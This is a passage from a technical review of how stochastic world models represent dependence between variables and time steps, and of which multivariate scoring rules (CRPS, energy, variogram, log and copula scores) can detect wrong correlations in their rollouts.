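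Variables can still become correlated over several steps. If the model draws a high speed for a car, the next step starts from that speed and moves the car further, so distance and speed end up correlated, as they should be. The design rules out dependence that arises within one step. Two drivers who see the robot step out will both brake in the same half second, but the model draws their reactions separately. If two drivers approach a narrow gap and each goes first half of the time, separate draws send both into the gap in a quarter of the rollouts. Shorter steps help if one driver is reacting to the other, because the reaction then falls in a later step, but not if both are reacting to something that the state leaves out.

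A full covariance matrix would capture correlations within a step, but for 1,000 variables it has 500,500 distinct entries. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes a smaller alternative that adds a few shared factors to the diagonal matrix. Each factor moves many variables together, and ten of them add only 10,000 numbers. Even with the right correlations, a Gaussian has a single peak, so in the narrow gap it would give the highest probability density to both drivers going halfway.

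A mixture density network, introduced in 1994, outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each. One Gaussian might describe the left driver going first, and another the right driver going first. To sample, the model picks one Gaussian at random according to the weights and draws all the variables from it, so the variables can be dependent even if each Gaussian is diagonal. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model predicted its next state with such a mixture.

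### Random latent states

Many world models that work from camera images make their predictions in a compressed representation, called a latent space. In the Dreamer series, as Zidan and colleagues describe, agents learn complex behavior entirely from rollouts in such a space. Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which splits the state into a memory hₜ and a random part zₜ:

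hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),  zₜ drawn from p(zₜ | hₜ).

A decoder turns hₜ and zₜ into a predicted image. During training, a second network infers zₜ from hₜ and the real image, and the loss moves p(zₜ | hₜ) toward the inferred distribution. In a rollout there is no real image, so the model samples zₜ from p(zₜ | hₜ).

The usual versions of the RSSM draw the components of zₜ independently given hₜ, and the decoder treats pixels as independent given hₜ and zₜ. Pixels can still vary together, because one component can affect many of them. If a component encodes whether the traffic light has turned red, a single draw determines whether both cars stop in the image. The memory then carries the draw forward, so the light can stay red in later steps. An RSSM can therefore express dependence between variables and between time steps, provided that it has learned to encode the shared cause in its latent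 state. If separate components encode the two drivers' choices at the gap, the model draws those choices independently given hₜ.

A single RSSM also has only one set of weights. It can sample whether there is ice, but it has no separate way to represent doubt about how the robot's wheels behave on ice. Representing that doubt separately requires an ensemble or something similar.

### Predictors that give a single future

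Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, have no image decoder. An encoder turns each observation into a list of features, and a predictor outputs the features of a future observation. The model can leave out details that don't matter for planning, such as the movement of every leaf. Most JEPA world models are deterministic and output one set of features for each future moment.

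*Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that when several futures are possible, the best output for a predictor trained with squared error is their average, E[Z | c], where Z is the future's features and c is what the model has seen. If a pedestrian is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average path runs straight through the obstacle, and the next step of the rollout starts from a position no real pedestrian would be in. Because the model predicts only one future, it also represents no dependence between outcomes.

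Huang tested planners on a simulated robot that has to get past an obstacle in 12 steps. Hidden randomness sends the robot along one of two routes. A planner that used only the average trajectory of a trained mixture model collided in 56% of attempts, while one that used the same model's full distribution collided in 0.25%. A planner with a single-Gaussian model never collided, but its paths were about 25% longer because the Gaussian put probability in the empty space between the routes. Huang built the task around branching futures, so we can infer little from it about the size of the effect in ordinary driving. The test also compares a distribution with an average, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong dependence between steps.

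### Predictors that give several

Several 2026 papers make JEPAs stochastic. Huang's earlier paper, *VJEPA* (2026), replaces the single output with an explicit distribution over future features. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) uses Dreamer's pairing of a predictor with a network that infers the random part, but applies it to hidden regions of still images rather than future states.

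A predictor that outputs several future steps at once has to link them somehow. Huang shows that it is not enough to give each step its own mixture. Take two equally likely routes and 12 steps. If the model picks a route separately at each step, every step has the right marginal, with half the probability on each side of the obstacle. But only 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 2,000, of the sampled trajectories stay on one side throughout. MDN-VJEPA instead picks one route per trajectory:

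p(s₁, …, s_T) = Σₖ πₖ × p(s₁ | k) × … × p(s_T | k),

where πₖ is the probability of route k. The marginals are the same as before, and all the trajectories now stay on their route. Within a route the steps are still independent in Huang's default version. A robot that is running slightly late at one step is therefore no more likely to be late at the next.

Huang also adds a training penalty for disagreement between these direct forecasts and forecasts built up one step at a time. The penalty compares the distributions at each future step separately, so it doesn't directly constrain dependence between steps. In the obstacle task, it slightly worsened the fit to the true distribution.

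Branch-JEPA outputs a fixed number of weighted futures. Each is a complete trajectory, so the steps within it are automatically consistent with one another. Song and colleagues trained the model with the energy score over the whole trajectory, where lower is better. They tested it on Argoverse 2, a large collection of recorded traffic, where the model receives five seconds of motion and predicts the next six.

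| Model | Energy score |
|---|---|
| One future | 2.84 |
| Mixture density network, six components | 2.38 |
| Six futures, separated only in the decoder | 2.11 |
| Six futures, separated in the latent space | 2.08 |

Most of the improvement comes from having six futures, not from separating them in the latent space, which Song and colleagues emphasize. Replacing the context-dependent weights with equal ones worsens the score by only about 1%. The model predicts the path of just one road user per scene, so it can represent how that road user's position at two seconds relates to its position at five, but not how two road users' paths relate to each other.

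Branch-JEPA represents each future as a single path with no spread around it. In Huang's obstacle task, a planner with a simplified predictor of this kind collided in 6% of attempts. It collided far less often than a planner using the average future, but much more often than one using a mixture that also represents variation within each route.

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models do not require the number of futures to be fixed in advance. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching to generate a whole block of future features at once. Training mixes the features z of a real future block with an equally large array of random noise n, as (1 − τ)n + τz, with τ between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture along with recent observations and planned actions, and learns the direction z − n from the noise to the real future. To predict, the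 model starts from fresh noise and moves in the learned direction.

Although the entries of the noise are independent, the network processes the whole block together, so any part of the output can depend on any other, with no particular limit on that dependence. (The weather model FGN, covered later, gets dependence across the globe from one shared noise vector.) But dependence can disappear between blocks, because the network receives only a limited history when it generates the next one. If the robot skidded on ice just before that history begins, the network may generate a dry road in the next block.

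Feng and colleagues designed EpicWorldModel for robots that have to look for things, such as a fridge outside the camera's view. A deterministic model may place the fridge where it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel instead samples several futures, and its planner adds a bonus for actions whose outcomes vary a lot between samples. This improved success rates by up to 22% compared with LeWorldModel, a deterministic JEPA.

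The bonus, however, is the variance of each feature averaged over all features. It depends only on marginals, so a planner that uses it can discard dependence that its world model represents. For example, two Gaussian features with a variance of 1 give the same bonus whether they are independent or have a correlation of 0.99, although there is much less to find out when they are correlated. Their joint entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, is then about 2 nats lower. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their bonus and entropy can be loose in such cases.

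### Keeping or redrawing an ensemble member

PETS trains an ensemble of five models, each on its own random resample of the data, and simulates 20 rollouts for every candidate plan. Chua and colleagues consider two rules for choosing which model predicts each step. TS∞ picks one model at the start of each rollout and uses it throughout, while TS1 picks a new one at random at every step.

Suppose the delivery robot drifts sideways by the same unknown amount at every step because one wheel is slightly worn. The drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 meters across the members of a large ensemble, and each step adds independent noise of 0.1 meters. The variance of the robot's sideways position after T steps is

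- T² × 0.1² + T × 0.1² if the rollout keeps its member, because the same drift adds up T times
- T × 0.1² + T × 0.1² if it redraws, because different drifts partly cancel.

| Steps | Spread, member kept (m) | Spread, member redrawn (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 1.41 |

Both schemes give the same distribution for a single step, so no single-step test can distinguish them. Their joint distributions differ, because any two steps have a correlation of 0.5 if the member is kept and 0 if it is redrawn. As a result, the marginal distributions of the robot's position also differ after 20 steps. If there is a wall 2 meters to the left, the robot ends up beyond it in 16% of rollouts when the member is kept and in 0.08% when it is redrawn.

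An evaluator who scores only the position after 20 steps would detect the error, even with a score that handles one quantity at a time, because position is a running total of the steps. But if two robots had wheels from the same worn batch, a model could predict the spread of each robot's position correctly and still miss that the robots drift the same way.

Keeping the same ensemble member is correct here because the wheel doesn't change during the trip. Chua and colleagues justify TS∞ the same way, by assuming that the true dynamics are fixed over time. Redrawing would be correct for something that changes at every step, such as gusts of wind, but that variation is ordinary step noise and doesn't need an ensemble.

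In experiments on four simulated control tasks, however, the way PETS propagated uncertainty made little difference, and performance depended much more on the type of model. This may be because PETS carries out only the first action of its best plan and then plans again, so it can correct a drift long before step 20. It also ranks plans by average reward, and a change in the spread of outcomes often doesn't change that ranking. A robot that has to commit to crossing a road has less opportunity to correct its plan.

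*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) used an ensemble to train a policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, and got the most robust results by redrawing the ensemble member at every step. With one member per episode, the policy could learn to exploit the errors of particular members. Redrawing makes such errors harder to exploit. This helps training, but it isn't evidence that the rollouts have the right distribution.

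*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) describes redrawing as the standard method and criticizes it for making rollouts too wide. In the drift example, redrawing makes them too narrow. Both can be true because the rollouts are being compared with different spreads. A particular robot has only one drift, so its positions after 20 steps vary by only 0.45 meters around a center that the agent doesn't know. Redrawing gives a spread of 0.63 meters, which is too wide for that one robot but too narrow for all the positions the agent should consider possible, which have a spread of 2.05 meters.

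Frauenknecht and colleagues train a policy on model rollouts, so they want the rollouts to resemble real experience. Their method, Infoprop, removes the spread from disagreement between ensemble members and stops a rollout when too much uncertainty has accumulated. It assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is close to correct. That assumption is unsafe for a planner that has to stay clear of the wall, which needs the wider distribution that includes the disagreement.

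Keeping the same ensemble member throughout each rollout also has a weakness when the ensemble is small. With five members, the rollouts form five clusters, one for each member's drift. About 5% of the correct distribution lies more than 4 meters from the center, but four out of five such ensembles would have no member that drifts that far.

Moment matching, another way of running an ensemble, loses more. In this method, which Chua and colleagues use as a comparison, the planner fits one Gaussian to all the simulated states after each step and draws every rollout's next state afresh from it. In the drift example, this gives the same spread at each step as redrawing members. But a rollout's position at step 20 is independent of its position at step 19, so the simulated robot typically jumps almost 0.9 meters between them. Such rollouts can be used to add up a cost per step, but not to determine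 whether the robot ever touched the wall. *HopCast* (2025) also found moment matching less well calibrated on average than ordinary sampled rollouts.

Some models avoid the choice by predicting further ahead in a single step. *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the time since the start as an input and predicts the state at that time directly. This keeps the predicted spread from growing without limit when the real motion settles down, but separate predictions for two times don't specify how the states at those times are related. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (2023), each ensemble member is a recurrent network trained on complete trajectories. It also forecasts complete trajectories, so the same member predicts every step of a trajectory.

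The choice also affects how the predicted outcomes of different plans depend on each other. If a planner tests "cross here" and "cross at the next corner" with the same member, both predictions use the same guess about the ice. If it uses new members for each plan, the next corner looks like an independent fallback. PETS averages each plan's reward separately and doesn't use this link, but a planner that keeps a second plan in reserve would need it. Latent and diffusion models don't provide the link automatically, and reusing the same random noise for both plans doesn't help unless that noise produces ice in both predictions.

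### How training shapes the joint distribution

Training can remove a dependence between steps that the architecture could express. Suppose a developer records 1,000 robots, each with its own constant drift, then cuts the recordings into single transitions and shuffles them. The data no longer show which transitions came from the same robot, so a model that predicts the next position from the present one fits them best by treating drift as fresh noise at every step. Its 20-step rollouts spread by 0.63 meters, the same as if it had redrawn ensemble members at each step, even though no other model without memory can get a better single-step log score.

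The developer can recover the dependence by training a model that remembers earlier steps on unshuffled recordings. The usual method is teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true states up to each step and predicts the next one. If a robot has moved 0.3 meters to the left in its first step, the best prediction for its second step is 0.15 meters to the left, because half of the variance comes from the lasting drift. In a rollout, a model that has learned this shifts each step according to the steps it has already sampled, so the spread after 20 steps is the correct 2.05 meters, even without an ensemble.

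Teacher forcing leaves out the effect of the model's own errors. It starts each training prediction from a true state, but in a rollout, each prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, which may be unlike anything in the data. An autoregressive loss addresses this by running the model on its own predictions during training and comparing the result with what happened.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, compared these ways of training on a single architecture. In their model, an ordinary network computes features of the current state, and a last layer with random weights turns the features into the predicted change. Training produces a Gaussian distribution over those weights. Each rollout draws one set of weights and uses it throughout, as if it were using one member of an unlimited ensemble.

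The training objective is

average over weight draws W of loss(W) + λ × KL(q, p),

where q is the learned distribution of the weights, p is a fixed starting distribution, and λ sets how strongly training holds q close to p. With the single-step log score as the loss and a suitable λ, this is the standard method. Brunzema and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the loss.

Training on longer sequences does little by itself. For fixed features, the teacher-forced log score over many steps provably has the same optimum as the single-step score, because it is a sum of single-step scores. Any benefit must come from the network learning different features.

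Changing the scoring rule matters more. Under the log score, a single data point's influence on the predicted mean grows without limit as the error grows, while under the CRPS that influence is bounded. In one test, a simulated point moved around a loop at varying speed, so 82% of the training data came from the slow parts. Models trained with the log score made large errors in the fast parts, and these errors raised their noise estimates everywhere. Models trained with the CRPS estimated a noise level close to the true one.

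Brunzema and colleagues then tested 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic. Every multi-step loss that trained stably did better overall than the single-step log score, and the CRPS versions beat their log-score counterparts. The autoregressive log score failed on all 13 chaotic systems because its gradients are unbounded and multiply from step to step.

The clearest results come from recordings of the Mini Wheelbot, a real robot that balances on a wheel. The table gives median errors, so lower is better. The kernel density loss is an earlier autoregressive method that scores many sampled rollouts together.

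| Training loss | Squared error after 1 step | Distance from the true state after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step log score | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| Teacher-forced log score | 0.005 | 0.403 |
| Teacher-forced CRPS | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Autoregressive log score | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Autoregressive kernel density | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Autoregressive CRPS | 0.010 | 0.021 |

The models with the best single-step predictions had the worst rollouts. Compared with the standard method, autoregressive training roughly doubled the single-step error but cut the error after 100 steps by a factor of more than ten. The energy distance, which compares the predicted and actual distributions, fell from 1.9 to about 0.2. The autoregressive CRPS model stayed stable for 700 steps, although training covered only 40 at a time. Brunzema and colleagues didn't compare their model with ensembles or use it for planning,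 so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to decisions.

A model can also produce better rollouts without having learned the right dependence from training. Both CRPS losses score each coordinate separately at each step and sum the scores, so they don't directly penalize a model for pairing the wrong speeds with the wrong positions. The autoregressive version also approximates the noise as a Gaussian that widens steadily and independently in each coordinate, which Brunzema and colleagues note becomes inaccurate when coordinates are strongly correlated. Any dependence in the rollouts comes from the architecture, which feeds each state into the next prediction and keeps one set of weights per rollout.

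The loss does not reward differences between weight draws either, because it averages the draws' separate scores, and that average is lowest when every draw equals the single best one. Only the KL term keeps the draws different. Bayesian theory determines how strong that term should be with the log score, but developers have to tune it with the CRPS. On several of the simulated systems, the true trajectory fell outside the predicted range more often with the autoregressive CRPS than with the kernel density loss, and a stronger KL term helped. If the draws are too similar, the model's single steps are plausible but its 20-step spread is far too narrow, as with the redrawn ensemble.

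## Which scores respond to a wrong correlation, and why do some barely move?

An evaluator testing a joint prediction usually has a set of rollouts and one record of what happened. The common scoring rules differ in what they need from the model and in which errors they miss.

| Score | Needs | Strictly proper for the joint distribution? | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, averaged over quantities | samples | no | all errors in dependence |
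| Energy score | samples | yes | none in principle |
| Variogram score | samples | no | errors shared by all quantities |
| Log score | a joint density | yes | none in principle |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | more samples than quantities | no | anything beyond means and covariances |
| Copula energy score | samples and many test cases | only in combination with a marginal score | errors in the marginals |

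### Scores based on distances

For a single quantity, let X and X′ be two independent samples from the forecast and y the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second rewards spread, and without it a forecaster would do best by putting every sample at the median. If a model makes only one prediction, the CRPS is its absolute error.

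Suppose three rollouts have a braking car traveling 8, 10 and 12 meters before it stops, and it actually travels 11. The average distance to the outcome is 5/3 meters, and the average distance between two different rollouts is 8/3 meters. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3 of a meter. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, call this the fair version. The standard version also counts each rollout's zero distance to itself, which gives 0.78 meters here and penalizes small ensembles. But the fair score is zero if two of the three rollouts are exactly right, no matter where the third one is. Lang and colleagues therefore train with a blend that is 95% fair and 5% standard.

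Averaging the CRPS over many quantities tests only their marginals. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) make this point about univariate scores in general in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*. For example, if an evaluator randomly shuffles the predicted speeds among the rollouts, the fast cars are no longer the distant ones, but the average CRPS stays exactly the same.

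The energy score replaces the absolute difference with the Euclidean distance between whole vectors:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Shuffling the speeds now changes the distances between points and therefore the score. Gneiting and Raftery, who introduced the energy score, showed that it is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean. The score depends on units. If one quantity is a length in centimeters and another is a speed in meters per second, the length dominates, so evaluators usually standardize each quantity first. A more general version raises every distance between points to a power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the score becomes the squared error of the mean, which doesn't depend on the rest of the distribution.

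### Scores aimed at dependence

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, introduced the variogram score because the energy score had a limited ability to detect wrong correlations. Their score looks at the gaps between pairs of quantities:

VS = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the evaluator chooses the weights wᵢⱼ and the order p. If two cars tend to be fast on the same occasions, the gap between their speeds is usually small. A model that treats the speeds as independent predicts gaps that are too large, which raises its score. The order determines which gaps matter most. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, explain that p = 0.5 is most sensitive when the two values are close together and p = 2 when they are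 far apart. The weights can favor pairs that the evaluator expects to be strongly related, such as neighboring locations.

The variogram score uses only the gaps between quantities, so any error that is the same for all of them cancels. A model that predicts every car 2 meters per second too fast gets the same score as a correct one. Random shifts shared by all the quantities also cancel, which is a more serious problem for testing dependence. Suppose bad weather slows all the cars by the same unknown amount, and a model leaves out the weather but gets each car's individual variation right. It predicts the right gaps and gets the best possible expected score, although it treats correlated speeds as independent. The CRPS would penalize this model because its predicted spread for each car is too narrow, so it makes sense to use the two scores together.

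The variogram score also uses only one average from the forecast for each pair of variables, the average value of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ. Two forecasts with the same averages for every pair get the same score, however different they are otherwise.

The log score has no such blind spots, but it needs a joint density, which latent-state and diffusion models don't readily supply. Branch-JEPA outputs six exact paths, so it gives almost every real outcome a density of zero and would get an infinite penalty. A density can be estimated from the rollouts, but Ziel and Berk (2019) note in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that such estimates become inefficient in higher dimensions and depend heavily on the estimation method. Alexander and colleagues also mention the criticism that the log score gives credit only for high probability at the outcome itself, not near it.

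The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids the density by using only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the samples:

DSS = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalizes a wide forecast. The second measures the error relative to the spread the model predicted in that direction. Suppose a model predicts the speeds of two cars, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. If both cars turn out one standard deviation faster than expected, the second term is about 1. If one is that much faster and the other that much slower, it is 20. With the same variances but no predicted correlation, it is 2 in both cases.

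For a Gaussian forecast, this score is equivalent to the log score. For other forecasts it is proper but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same means and covariances get the same score. In the narrow gap where one of two drivers must go first, a model that gets the two possibilities right can therefore get the same score as a single Gaussian centered on both drivers going halfway. The score also requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is only possible if there are more samples than quantities. A trajectory with 10 variables over 20 steps has 200 quantities and needs at least 201 rollouts for each test case, while PETS simulates 20 per plan. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) calls the resulting numerical problems a major limitation of the score.

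### Scoring the copula

Ziel and Berk separate the dependence from the marginals before scoring it. They convert every quantity to its percentile, as in Sklar's theorem, and apply the energy score to the percentiles, which gives the copula energy score. This score does not respond to errors in the marginals, so they multiply it by an average CRPS, which does. They prefer multiplying to adding because the CRPS has units, such as meters, and percentiles do not. The weight of dependence in a sum would change if the evaluator switched from meters to centimeters.

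Ziel and Berk state in Theorem 1 that the combined score is strictly proper if both of its component scores are and the marginals are continuous. However, the evaluator has to average each score over the test cases before multiplying them. Multiplying the scores for each case first gives more weight to cases with a large CRPS, so the copula that fits those cases best can beat the true one. The theorem is stated for the single-case product, but their estimator corrects for this by subtracting the covariance between the two scores.

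A harder problem is that the formula needs the percentile of the real outcome within its *true* marginal distribution, which nobody knows. Using the model's own marginals instead can reward a bad model. If its predicted spread is too wide, the real outcomes all land near the middle of its percentiles, and Ziel and Berk warn that such a forecast can score better than the true distribution. They propose ranking each quantity's percentiles across all test cases and replacing them with evenly spaced values. This requires many test cases and assumes that the model's percentiles put the cases in the right order, even if their values are wrong.

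### Why the energy score barely moves

The energy score is strictly proper and needs only samples, which suits world models, but it can respond only weakly to wrong correlations because of how Euclidean distance combines quantities. The squared distance between two independent draws is a sum with one term per quantity, and its average depends only on the marginals. Correlations change how much the sum varies around that average. For 100 independent quantities with equal spread, the squared distance typically deviates from its average by about 14%. If neighboring quantities have a correlation of 0.3, the deviation is about 15%. The score averages the square root of the squared distance, which leaves very little of this difference.

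Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, works out how little. The energy distance D² is the forecast's expected energy score minus that of the true distribution. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian and close to each other, and both are nearly isotropic, meaning that all quantities have about the same variance λ² and only weak correlations. Then for large d

D² ≈ ‖μ‖² / (λ√(8d)) + [2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)² − ‖μ‖⁴] / (8dλ³√(8d)).

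Here d is the number of quantities, μ is the error in the means and Δ is the error in the covariance matrix. ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of Δ, and tr Δ is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the errors in the variances.

Errors in the means appear in the first term, which is divided by λ, while errors in the covariances appear only in the second, which is divided by λ³. Errors in the means therefore dominate in any number of dimensions when all errors are small compared with the spread λ.

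In the second term, errors in the correlations between neighbors count about 1/d as much as a systematic error in the variances, where d is the number of dimensions. If every variance is wrong by the same amount δ, the errors add up before they are squared, so (tr Δ)² is d²δ². The correlation errors enter only through ‖Δ‖², which squares each one separately, so d of them contribute an amount proportional to d.

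Take 100 quantities with a variance of 1, for which √(8d) is about 28.3. A model whose mean is off by 0.1 for every quantity has ‖μ‖² = 100 × 0.01 = 1, which adds 1/28.3 ≈ 0.035 to the energy score. Now suppose instead that the means are right but the model misses a correlation of 0.3 between each quantity and the next. There are 99 such pairs, and each appears twice in the covariance matrix, so ‖Δ‖² = 198 × 0.09 ≈ 17.8. This adds

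2 × 17.8 / (800 × 28.3) ≈ 0.0016.

A perfect forecast would have an expected energy score of about 7.05 in this case, so missing all these correlations raises the score by 0.02%.

The same errors look very different under the log score.

| Error in the forecast | Increase in energy score | Increase in log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Every mean off by 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| Every variance 1.3 instead of 1 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
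| Correlation of 0.3 between neighbors missing | 0.0016 | 5.2 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between all pairs missing | 0.05 | 16 |

The penalty for the small error in the means is more than 20 times as large as the penalty for the missing neighbor correlations under the energy score, but a tenth as large under the log score.

The last row shows that the energy score is much better at detecting errors in system-wide correlations. All 4,950 pairs are wrong instead of 99, and the score rises by more than it does for the error in the means. (That row comes from a direct calculation, because correlations this widespread are too far from isotropic for Langmore's formula, which would give 0.08.) Stronger shared causes are even easier to detect. If ten coin tosses always all land the same way, with heads and tails equally likely, treating them as independent raises the expected energy score by 39%. A world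 model may therefore get a visibly worse energy score if it ignores ice affecting every car in the scene, but may not if it mismatches each car's speed and position.

Langmore's general expansion assumes that the two distributions are close relative to their spread and have enough finite moments. The simple formula also needs them to be nearly isotropic. In numerical tests with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions, it predicted the energy distance well for Gaussians, but it did not describe covariance errors well for distributions with infinite variance or strong skew. Standardizing a robot's state variables makes their variances equal but leaves strong correlations in place, so the numbers above are a rough guide to the size of the effect and are not calibrated to any particular world model.

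Earlier work on statistical testing reached a similar conclusion. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that, in the high-dimensional limit it studies, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. The paper constructs an alternative that detects more but still misses differences between distributions whose low-dimensional marginals agree.

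### The same contrast in real forecasts

In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) forecast temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at 96 Korean weather stations, up to 48 hours ahead, as a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. They then set the predicted correlations to zero, kept the marginals fixed and scored the forecasts again. The log score worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, while the energy score worsened by less than 1%.

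There are only five quantities here, so high dimension can't explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from the two pressure measures, which are almost perfectly correlated. For two Gaussian quantities with correlation r, leaving out the correlation worsens the expected log score by −½ log(1 − r²) nats. This penalty is 0.05 nats at a correlation of 0.3 and 2 nats at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues note that mistaking a perfect correlation for none raises the energy score by only 7%.

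Whether those nats matter depends on what the forecast is for. Without the correlations, the predicted spread of the difference between the two pressures became 9 times wider at one hour and 32 times wider at 48 hours, which would ruin any decision based on that difference. But when Yi and Seo scored the predicted probability of a rare combination of heat and dry air, removing the correlations changed the score by between −4.2% and +0.7%, where negative values are improvements. The log score can therefore reveal an error in dependence, but it can also exaggerate how much that error matters for a particular decision.

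### A unique minimum can be shallow

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but not by how much. An extreme example is the average CRPS plus a millionth of the energy score. This sum is strictly proper because the energy score is, by a general result that Pic and colleagues state. But it is almost as insensitive to dependence as the average CRPS alone.

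Propriety also doesn't determine how a score ranks two imperfect forecasts. Pic and colleagues stress that evaluators usually have to compare such forecasts, since no available model is exactly right. When Yi and Seo lowered the minimum their model imposes on its predicted uncertainties and retrained the model, the log score improved at all six forecast times but the energy score got worse at five of them, even though both scores are strictly proper.

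A score that changes only slightly may still be a good detector. Ziel and Berk argue that percentage changes are the wrong measure, and that evaluators should compare the difference between two models' scores with how much that difference varies across test cases. When the neighbor correlations are missing, the difference is 0.0016. With unlimited rollouts, it would vary by only about 0.001 from case to case, so a few dozen cases would be enough to establish it.

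With only 100 rollouts per test case, however, random sampling alone moves each energy score by about 0.07, more than 40 times the effect evaluators are looking for. Yi and Seo reduce this noise by drawing 1,000 samples in each of two batches and giving every model the same random numbers. Sharing random numbers helps much less when the models turn noise into predictions in unrelated ways, as a diffusion model and an ensemble do.

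### Training on the energy score

Developers also use the energy score as a training loss. It suits models that can generate samples but have no usable density, and the true joint distribution minimizes it. *EnScale* (2025), a model that adds regional detail to climate simulations, applies it to all locations jointly to capture the dependence between them.

A joint loss tests only the relationships among quantities it scores together. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) trains models that stand in for small-scale processes missing from a coarse simulation. Its loss computes the energy score at each time separately and averages the results. This tests how the variables relate to one another at one moment but, like an average CRPS, does not test how the errors at one time relate to those at the next. Song and colleagues avoided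 this limit with Branch-JEPA by scoring complete trajectories.

Even when the loss covers the right quantities, a shallow minimum affects what the model learns. A network with limited data and capacity never reaches the minimum, so it matters which errors training corrects first. Langmore compares the energy score with an ideal loss for learning covariances, ‖Δ‖², which weighs every entry equally. The leading covariance part of the energy distance is proportional to 2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)², so it gives extra weight to the total error in the variances. The cosine similarity between the two losses' gradients, taken with respect to the eigenvalues of Δ, is

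S = (2 + γ²) / √(4 + γ²(4 + d)), where γ² = (tr Δ)² / ‖Δ‖².

A value of 1 means that both losses push the covariances in the same direction, and 0 means that they push in perpendicular directions. If the variances are systematically too large or too small, the energy score mostly corrects them first. After that, if the correlations span the whole system, S rises to a constant that does not shrink with d, and learning becomes efficient. If they are local, S falls toward zero as d grows, because small random errors left in the variances still dominate the gradient.

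For example, suppose a model misses the neighbor correlations of 0.3 and its variances have independent random errors of about 0.1. With 100 quantities, S is about 0.67. With 10,000, it is about 0.09, and training would mostly correct the small remaining errors in the variances. If the variances were exactly right, S would be 1 in both cases, though the gradient would still be weak. The analysis ignores how a network's weights affect the eigenvalues, so it predicts only a tendency, not a learning curve.

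Lang and colleagues compared training losses for AIFS-CRPS, a learned global weather model. They trained versions with the same architecture and data on the average CRPS, on the energy score over the whole globe, and on a local energy score that evaluates each grid point together with its neighbors. The local score misses long-range dependence, so they added a tenth of the global energy score to make the combined loss strictly proper. Forecast skill for 2022 was about the same outside the tropics. Within the tropics, the version trained with the local score did best, and the version trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the one trained on the CRPS.

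They then trained twelve smaller models and measured how much their forecasts varied at each spatial scale. The global energy score constrained small-scale variability poorly and showed no advantage over the CRPS, even though only the energy score depends on how locations vary together. This fits Langmore's analysis, since the correlation between the weather at nearby points is local, in a system with tens of thousands of quantities. Losses that scored large and small scales separately produced much more realistic fields.

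The models were small, with a grid spacing of about one degree, and were trained on a shortened schedule. Lang and colleagues caution that larger models might reduce the differences. Each loss also handled one weather variable at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether training on the energy score helps a model learn how wind and temperature vary together. Among the losses that separated scales, the weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as how the loss represented space, and the choice between multivariate scores mattered less.

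## How much data does it take to detect a wrong correlation?

The score differences in the examples so far are averages over unlimited outcomes, but an evaluator may have only a few dozen. Statisticians have disagreed since 2013 about how many outcomes it takes to detect a wrong correlation.

The disagreement began with *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013). Pinson and Tastu simulated 1,000 outcomes of two Gaussian quantities and compared a perfect forecast with forecasts that had the wrong mean, variance or correlation. They judged the energy score by its relative change, the percentage by which an error raises the average score above the perfect forecast's.

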